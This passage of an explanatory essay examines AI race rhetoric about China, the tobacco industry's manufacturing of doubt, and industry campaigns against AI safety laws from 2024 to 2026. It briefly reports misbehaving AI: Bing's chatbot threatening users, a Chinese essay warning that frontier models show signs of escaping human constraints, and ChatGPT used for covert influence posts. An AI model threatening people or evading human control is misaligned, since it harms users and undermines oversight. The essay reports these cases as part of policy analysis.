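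Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including defences of chip sales to China. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. One post, which may not have been about chips, was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI.

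### Blaming China for opposition at home

Some investors and officials also claim that China is behind American protests against data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that "foreign-sourced dark money" was paying for some of the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government and said one had received millions of dollars. Reporters who checked that group's tax documents found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Both organisations denied the accusation.

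There has been some real interference. In June OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. A Chinese company with local governments as clients probably ran the accounts, and OpenAI saw no sign that the posts had changed the debate. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that the social network X had identified 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese influence operation, and in August linked about 200 of them to posts about American AI and energy policy.

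In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, which is more opposition than two hundred accounts could explain. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had found little sign of a coordinated Chinese effort by June, though he could not rule out secret payments. By then the claim of a Chinese campaign had nevertheless reached Congress, where the chairman of the House energy committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. The claim suited O'Leary, because a foreign plot would be easier to dismiss than neighbours worried about their electricity bills.

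### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Chinese policy documents mostly treat AI as a way to raise economic productivity. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which started much of the American talk of a race. But its main national plan for using the technology, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. An article by China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer.

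Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would first have to learn by acting in the physical world.

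A state racing for superintelligence would probably gather its best chips in one place. Liu found no sign that Beijing had tried to centralise computing power. A Foreign Affairs article reported that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for more computing capacity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

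This is better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. A government that wanted superintelligence but could not buy the chips might look much the same as one that did not want it. The lack of a central project is better evidence of what China wants, since it could have pooled the chips it already had.

Distillation is also ambiguous evidence of what Chinese companies are aiming for. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Copying shows that these companies badly want to keep up, but a company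 that only wanted to sell a good chatbot would have the same reason to copy.

The newest evidence is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders see AI only as a new kind of electricity. But it is not government policy, and an official who believes in superintelligence could conclude either that China should seek limits on it or that China must build it first.

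China is competing in AI, and some of its companies hope to build superintelligence, but there is no good public evidence that its government is racing to get there before the United States. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view, and add that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### Why alarm may still be warranted

A government can change its aims faster than its rivals can notice. If Chinese leaders decided next year to put their best engineers and chips into one secret project, public plans written in 2026 would not reflect it. China would start from a strong position, because its companies are only months behind the Americans and it has plenty of spare electricity.

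American intelligence has also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. In the 1960s, after the missile gap scare, American forecasts repeatedly predicted fewer missiles than the Soviets went on to build. A government that remembered only the false alarms would miss real advances by a rival. A warning can also be true when the person giving it has something to sell. Lanphier would have had the same interest in selling missiles if the Soviets really had been building hundreds.

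Preparing for an unlikely threat can also make sense. Suppose being caught unprepared would cost ten times as much as preparing, and preparing would prevent that loss completely. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent can honestly support preparation, and inflates the threat only if they tell the public the chance is 80 percent.

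The calculation changes if preparing provokes the rival. If that adds a further loss of 3 whenever the rival was not already racing, preparing is worthwhile only when the chance of a real threat is above about 31 percent. Some measures provoke much less than others. Protecting model weights from theft and improving intelligence on Chinese data centres would help whether or not China is racing, and would give it little reason to start. Cutting safety tests to stay ahead is far harder to justify on a weak suspicion, because it increases the danger of losing control of AI even if the suspicion is wrong.

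## How doubt about a danger is produced, and whom it serves

A company can profit from exaggerating a rival's progress, and it can also profit from making its own product look safer than it is. American cigarette makers left the fullest record of the second practice, because lawsuits forced them to release their internal documents.

### The tobacco strategy

In 1953 doctors at the Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. That December the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which regretted in one memo that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

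The firm's president, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health about ten years earlier. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports that he advised that denying the findings would look self-interested and demanding more science would work better. Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill also thought it shortsighted to attack the researchers personally. People trusted scientists because they seemed to have no stake in the answer, and Hill wanted some of that trust for the industry.

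On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to pay for research and to appoint a board of independent scientists. Some of this was defensible, since lung cancer does have several causes and some eminent scientists did have doubts. But the companies' own staff were less doubtful. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

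By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council had awarded more than $130 million in grants, and the work it funded had led to nearly 2,600 published papers. Much of the work was good, but little of it was about smoking. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the council funded said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the law firm Covington & Burling had written in 1963 that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

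Hill's staff also looked for friendly experts and listed the most vocal sceptics. The companies paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that the companies also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies used his sound research to draw attention away from cigarettes.

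Whatever the researchers found, the companies could call for more certainty. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy in 1972 as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In 1985 R.J. Reynolds was still telling newspaper readers that the question was open. Scientists can always study a question further, so a company can demand more certainty for as long as it likes.

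Attacks on critics came later, despite Hill's advice. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla describe threats to buy advertisements listing the flaws in critics' studies. Two cigarette companies also worked with politicians to stop the government from funding Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.

The companies gained credibility from the people and institutions they paid. Time magazine reported in 1954 that the industry had "organized to nail down the facts". At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the research council had funded. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, the companies also promoted voluntary codes of conduct that they knew did not work, partly to gain standing with governments.

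Sugar companies used some of these methods before cigarette makers did. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, they set up a similar research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director. The tobacco campaign ended in defeat in 2006, when an American court found that the companies had broken the law against racketeering, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports.

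It is harder to say how much the strategy achieved. In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 92 percent did in 1999. Opinion and policy might have changed slowly even without the strategy, because smoking was an ingrained habit, even among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money.

### How true results can mislead

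Weatherall and colleagues built a model to see whether the strategy could work without those other influences. In the model, scientists compare an established treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist who favours the new treatment tries it a fixed number of times in every round and shares the results. Policy makers do no research but hear from some of the scientists. They start out leaning against the new treatment.

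They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. The propagandist never invents or alters a result.

Everyone in the model revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose the new treatment works for 55 percent of patients. An official knows the figure is either 55 or 45 percent, and is initially 25 percent confident that it is 55, which is odds of 1 to 3. The official multiplies those odds by 55/45 for each patient who recovers and divides them by 55/45 for each who does not.

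Ten scientists treat ten patients each and report 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3 successes. The total is 55 out of 100, which is what the better treatment should produce on average. The propagandist sends the official only the three studies with the fewest successes. The official also hears directly from five of the scientists, who report 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4 successes.

| What the official takes into account | Her belief that the new treatment is better |
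|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| Her five scientists | 53% |
| Her five scientists and the propagandist's three studies | 18% |
| The same, but she notices that one study is a repeat and ignores it | 25% |
| All ten scientists | 71% |
| All ten scientists and the propagandist's three repeats | 33% |

The propagandist leaves her further from the truth than she started, although every number she has seen is accurate. If she spots the repeated study, she only gets back to 25 percent. She avoids being misled only if she reads all ten studies and recognises the repeats. In many of the simulations that Weatherall and colleagues ran, policy makers became almost certain of the wrong answer while every scientist was more than 99 percent sure of the right one.

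The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance, which happens more often when studies are small. If the treatment works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-patient studies will show fewer than five successes, while about 13 percent of hundred-patient studies will show fewer than fifty. The number of studies matters even more than their size. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 patients into studies.

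| Patients per study | Number of studies | Share that point the wrong way | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

Someone who reads everything learns about as much from 100 small studies as from one large one, but a propagandist can pick out 26 of the small ones to support their case. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing.

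A propagandist can also run studies and publish only the convenient ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could call each patient a separate study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. But sharing other people's results costs less and is harder to detect, because the results come from honest scientists.

Having more scientists study a danger can make it easier for a propagandist to mislead officials. If an official has time to listen to only five scientists, she still hears from five when the field grows from ten to fifty, but the propagandist has five times as many studies to choose from. A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist because misleading results have more time to accumulate.

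Reporters can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues model a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, however lopsided the evidence is. In their model, policy makers still reach the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist picked two results at random.

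The official in the model is rather naive, since she never asks why the propagandist sends only bad news. If she knew that ten small studies of a good treatment usually include two or three poor results, seeing three would not convince her that the treatment is bad. Real officials are often warier, but they can be wary only when they know who chose the evidence.

For AI, the model applies best to dangers that researchers can test repeatedly, such as a chatbot helping beginners break into computers. Some small studies would find no effect by chance, and a company could circulate those. The model fits loss of control much less well, because nobody has run a trial of a superintelligence. A doubter has no results to select and can point out that there are none.

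### Doubt about superintelligence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises a 2018 paper by the institute's director, Seth Baum. He asked whether people might use doubt about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Baum separates intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which is doubt voiced in public for some other purpose. A professor who thinks superintelligence is centuries away and explains why is an intellectual sceptic. If a company pays for the professor's lecture tour because it dislikes a bill, the company's scepticism is politicised, even though the professor is sincere. One person can have both motives.

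Baum saw several reasons why AI was vulnerable to campaigns to spread doubt. Large companies were developing it and could lose money if governments restricted it. They had as much to spend on a campaign as the tobacco industry, and some of them ran the search engines and social networks where people would read about AI.

Those who wanted to spread doubt could also draw on honest doubters. AI researchers had made grand promises in the 1950s and 1960s, and governments cut their funding when little came of those promises. Many older researchers therefore distrusted talk of superintelligence and worried that more hype would lead to more cuts. They didn't need industry money to say so, which made them more persuasive.

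The people who know most about AI are also the ones who build it. Baum compares this to leaving the study of smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. The uncertainty about AI's dangers may last, because nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the fairly simple physics that climate scientists can rely on for the core of their case.

Even so, Baum found that little of the scepticism was politicised in 2018. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not attack their opponents. Of 45 projects then trying to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum did see hints of politics among academics protecting their field and among technology executives with reasons to avoid regulation, including Mark Zuckerberg, but he had no evidence of what those executives privately believed. His survey also covers a time before companies had much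 to lose from AI rules and before the organised campaigns of 2024 to 2026.

Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, but Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares people who dismiss AI risk with those who deny climate change. He sorts their objections into six groups. He also gives conflicts of interest as one cause of their doubts, since a researcher whose salary and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI is dangerous.

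This is a reasonable point, but the comparison with climate change is weak. Yampolskiy relies on a consensus within "the AI Safety community", which mostly consists of people who joined because they were worried. Baum found no scientific consensus on superintelligence. A disinterested person could hold many of the objections Yampolskiy lists, such as that other problems are more urgent. Calling such people deniers can be a way to avoid their arguments, much as attacking critics was for the tobacco companies.

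### Who pays for the research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for signs of the tobacco strategy in computer science. They listed the research faculty at four leading universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They then searched the professors' websites for evidence of funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Faculty whose funding could be traced | Had received grants or awards from the companies | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
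|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last figure has become well known, and *Smokescreen* (Hiscott 2025) gives it as the share of all ethics faculty at these universities. But Abdalla and Abdalla could not trace the funding of another 16 people who had written about ethics. If none of those 16 had ties, the share would be 65 percent. The count also includes anyone whose only tie was one internship or scholarship years earlier.

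The companies do not seem to have singled out ethics for funding. Among professors working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received grants or awards, which is also 58 percent. The simplest explanation is that technology companies pay for much AI research, some of it by people who also write about ethics.

The count does not show whether funded researchers reach friendlier conclusions than unfunded ones, but money could still affect which questions they ask. A professor who hopes for a company grant might study how to make a face-recognition system equally accurate for everyone rather than whether the police should use it. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". This is stronger evidence of influence, though it concerns the company's employees and not the academics it funds.

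Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse technology companies of planning any of this. They point out that lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, while nobody has forced technology companies to release similar files. The European Environment Agency suggests that most known cases of manufactured doubt involve industry partly because such campaigns are expensive and partly because disclosed documents exposed them. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often other groups, or companies that never had to release their files, have done the same.

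### Asking for evidence first

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements from members of Congress, investors and academics, and argues that setting the standard of evidence too high can be a way to put off rules indefinitely.

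There is a serious case for waiting. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants no new rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a library book would, banning the answer inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from AGI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against. A government that acts on a wrong guess may also neglect a real danger elsewhere.

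Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is lopsided because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents may surface in court. Waiting for public evidence of danger before acting therefore rewards companies for keeping such evidence private.

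A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 39 percent.

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess which calls for more evidence were about AI and which came from opponents of action on tobacco or the climate. It is hard to tell, but the same words can be false about one danger and true about another. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas in 2024 nobody had direct evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had ties to AI businesses, which the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, though the ties do not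 make its argument wrong.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. Process rules might make developers register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

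Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a kind of AI system will cause $50 billion of damage, starting in two years. Banning it now would prevent $5 billion of damage on average but cost $10 billion in lost benefits, so the people who want to wait are right about the ban. But suppose a reporting rule costing $50 million would reveal within a year whether the danger was real. The government would then ban the system only if it needed to, which is worth $4 billion on average, or 80 times what the rule costs.

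Both sides can therefore be right about different rules. Someone who says the evidence is too thin for a ban should usually welcome an easy way to gather more, such as reporting rules. A company that cites the lack of evidence to oppose those rules too gives better reason to suspect it wants delay, though it could honestly think that regulators would learn nothing useful from the reports or that the burden would fall hardest on small firms.

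The calculation assumes that the answer arrives before the damage. That is plausible for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. With loss of control, the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. Waiting for it would then be useless, and a government would have to base its decision on indirect evidence, such as how smaller systems behave in tests.

### Who would gain from doubt

Nobody has published internal files that show an AI company deciding to spread doubt about the dangers of AI. Outsiders can only infer a company's motives from what it would gain, which depends on whom it persuades.

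| Audience | What a racer gains if they doubt the danger | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Weaker or later rules | Rivals escape the rules too |
| Customers | Sales | Lawsuits and lost trust if the harm is real |
| Staff | Easier hiring and fewer resignations | Employees take fewer precautions |
| Rivals | Nothing | Rivals go faster and take less care |

Merely delaying a rule can be worth a lot to a company. Suppose the rule would cost it $50 million a month. Postponing it by a year would save $600 million, so a $20 million campaign is worth paying for if it has even a 4 percent chance of success. The company only has to make enough officials feel that the safety of its product is still an open question, without convincing anyone that the product is safe.

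Companies can reassure customers and staff more quietly. A business that hears the risks are exaggerated may buy an AI system this year instead of waiting. Engineers who think they are building something dangerous may leave, as Joseph Rotblat did, or tell their colleagues why they are worried. But it is risky for the company if its staff doubt the danger, because they have to notice when something goes wrong.

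An AI company's incentive to deny a danger is close to a tobacco company's as long as the harm falls on other people. A cigarette maker could privately accept that smoking killed its customers and still profit by denying it. An AI company might do the same with harms such as scams or privacy violations, where politicised scepticism is most likely to benefit the company.

A company has less reason to spread doubt about a danger that would destroy it along with everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, both teams would do twice as well under complete safety as they do by racing, so a team that believed in the danger would want regulators to believe in it too.

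If an AI company fights a rule that would bind all its rivals, its leaders may honestly think the danger is small, or expect a foreign rival to ignore the rule. They may also care more about next year's income than about a disaster that might come later. Their opposition therefore doesn't show that they secretly agree with the people warning of catastrophe. The tobacco companies' files showed that the companies knew what their executives denied in public, but an AI company's files might show that people there had convinced themselves of what suited them.

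Rivals are the only audience a racer should not want to reassure. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), by the economist Edward Lazear, explains part of the reason using workers who compete for a promotion. Suppose two sales managers want a job that pays $50,000 more, and either can raise their chance of getting it by 2 percentage points by hiding a customer's file from the other. Hiding the file is then worth $1,000. If the job paid $500,000 more, hiding the file would be worth $10,000. If both managers do it, their chances are even again, but the company has lost two customers. Lazear concluded that firms may do better with smaller pay gaps when employees can harm each other's work.

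By the same logic, a prize as large as superintelligence would make almost any way of slowing a rival worth trying. But persuading a rival that there is no danger speeds it up, because it drops its precautions. The table uses the 2013 model to show the harm this would do, giving a team's best reply to three rivals when μ and enmity are both 1.

| Rival's safety level | Team's best safety level | Team's chance of winning | Team's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
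|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full precautions) | 0.82 | 67% | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.5 (the usual equilibrium) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0 (convinced there is no danger) | 0.33 | 22% | 0.07 | 93% |

A team does more than seven times as well against a fully cautious rival as against one that sees no danger. It therefore has a reason to keep its rivals worried, and perhaps to exaggerate the danger to them, rather than discredit their safety researchers. Ordinary sabotage makes a rival's product worse without harming the saboteur, but a rival that stops listening to its safety team might cause a disaster that kills everyone.

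A racing team's rivals can hear what it tells regulators. Suppose a public campaign has a one-in-five chance of convincing the rival that there is no danger. Convincing the rival would lower the team's payoff by 0.18, so the average loss would be about 0.035, or 14 percent of what the team expected to get. The campaign would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than that from regulators, customers and staff.

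In practice the loss may be much smaller. A rival has its own engineers and test results, and it knows why a competitor would play down the risk, so a message that persuades a senator may not persuade the rival. The rival may also be moving as fast as it can already. If several companies pay for a campaign together, as 14 tobacco companies and trade groups did in 1954, each knows where the message came from.

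That protection depends on the companies not believing their own message. A tobacco industry lawyer recalled that many of the industry's officials in 1953 really expected the link between smoking and cancer to be disproved. If an AI company's leaders made the same mistake, the company could cut its precautions even if no rival persuaded it to.

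## Campaigns against AI safety work, 2024 to 2026

### California's SB 1047

The first big American fight over an AI safety law was about California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed later that year. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required their developers to write a safety plan before training, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

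Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, led the opposition. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticise it. The final bill partly reflected the focus on marginal risk that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, wanted, since it did not count harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

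Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identified four claims by opponents that did not match the text.

| Claim | Who made it | What the bill said |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to prove that a model could never cause a catastrophe | Andreessen Horowitz and others | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty; in the final version, reasonable care |
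| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator, which funds startups | Perjury covered only statements that the developer knew were false; the final version dropped it |
| The shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist | Unclear in June 2024; in the final version, only models "controlled by a developer" |
| The rules would burden startups and academics | Li, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group | Only models above $100 million, or $10 million for further training of such a model |

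The first two claims were plainly wrong, but the third is harder to judge. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) said open-source developers could "rest easy" because the rule covered only models under a developer's control. But its proposed definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so Li had some reason to worry until the legislature fixed the wording.

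Andreessen Horowitz's version of the fourth claim also had some basis. The firm said the bill covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, whatever the cost. The committee's June text did set the threshold for fine-tuning only in computing power, and the $10 million minimum came later. But the computing threshold was almost a third of the one for a new model, far more than a student or a small startup could use.

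Opponents also had sound objections. An early version of the bill exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the committee deleted the exemption. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) lists other objections, such as the risk of conflicting state laws. Critics also thought that yearly audits would lock in standards before anyone knew what good practice was. Even under the final bill, a jury might have found it careless to release a powerful open model, because users can strip out its safeguards cheaply.

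Some of the false claims spread widely. Li made hers in Fortune without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Several members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill forced companies to follow federal guidance that did not exist yet, but the final text only told developers to "consider" such guidance. Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter. A governor reading these statements would have seen a growing list of respected opponents, several of whom were relying on one another.

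The record shows that the claims were false or misleading, but not that they were lies, as Lovely calls them. Andreessen Horowitz did not answer his request for comment. The firm had an obvious financial interest, and Casado had already retracted its earlier claim that researchers had solved the "black box" problem in AI models, which it made in a 2023 letter to President Biden. But people who distrust regulators often assume the worst about a vague bill, and Lovely himself says that two critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, argued in good faith.

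The campaign probably weakened the bill before the veto. Brookings thinks the false claim about certainty helped get "reasonable assurance" replaced with the less demanding "reasonable care". However, Anthropic requested the most important concession, which stopped the state from suing over poor safety practices until they had caused serious harm or were about to.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August. In his veto message of September 29, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that the bill would burden startups, so the veto is poor evidence that the misrepresentations persuaded him. The controversy may still have made the bill easier to reject.

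### The charge against Anthropic and the OpenAI subpoenas

A year later, the targets were the groups and companies that supported such laws. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that he was afraid of where AI was going. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups.

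Anthropic had recently endorsed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Newsom signed in September 2025. Dario Amodei replied to Sacks a week later that Anthropic did not want to harm startups and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. His reply answers the complaint about startups fairly well but does not settle whether Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests. Sacks gave no evidence about Anthropic's motives. His accusation mattered more than a competitor's would have because he was helping to write federal policy. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a policy Sacks had supported before he accused Anthropic.

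The dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas began the same week. Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had sponsored SB 1047 and campaigned for SB 53. On October 10 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena, a legal demand for documents, covered his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

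OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Calvin replied that Musk had not funded Encode.

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money and Musk, but not the demand for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It is also weaker for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had taken no part in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring. Lawyers routinely ask for more than they need, so a broad demand does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. But Joshua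 Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Whatever its purpose, a subpoena can harm a small group. If answering one takes 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, it costs $50,000. OpenAI would hardly notice that amount, but it could pay a junior campaigner for most of a year. Johnston said insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed before Calvin made his subpoena public.

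### Leading the Future and the attack on Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to help defeat its critics in Congress. Leading the Future's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, had both worked for Fairshake. Moffatt also runs Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm later paid influencers to warn about China.

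The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the election authorities, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Nearly all of that came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

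The super PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that it supported politicians who wanted "a smart national regulatory framework" and opposed "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In practice, that framework meant one federal law that would override state laws. The group planned to avoid mentioning AI in its advertising and talk about whatever voters in a district cared about, such as jobs or immigration.

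Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the main author of the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When the group announced its campaign against him in November 2025, its leaders described the act as the kind of state law that would slow American progress and help China win the race. One of its advertisements attacked Bores for his former job at the software company Palantir and that company's work for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's donors.

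By the Democratic primary in June 2026, the group's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent over $8 million against Bores, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs". But a rival network, Public First, had spent $15 million to help him, almost twice as much, so the advertising against him cannot be the whole explanation for his loss.

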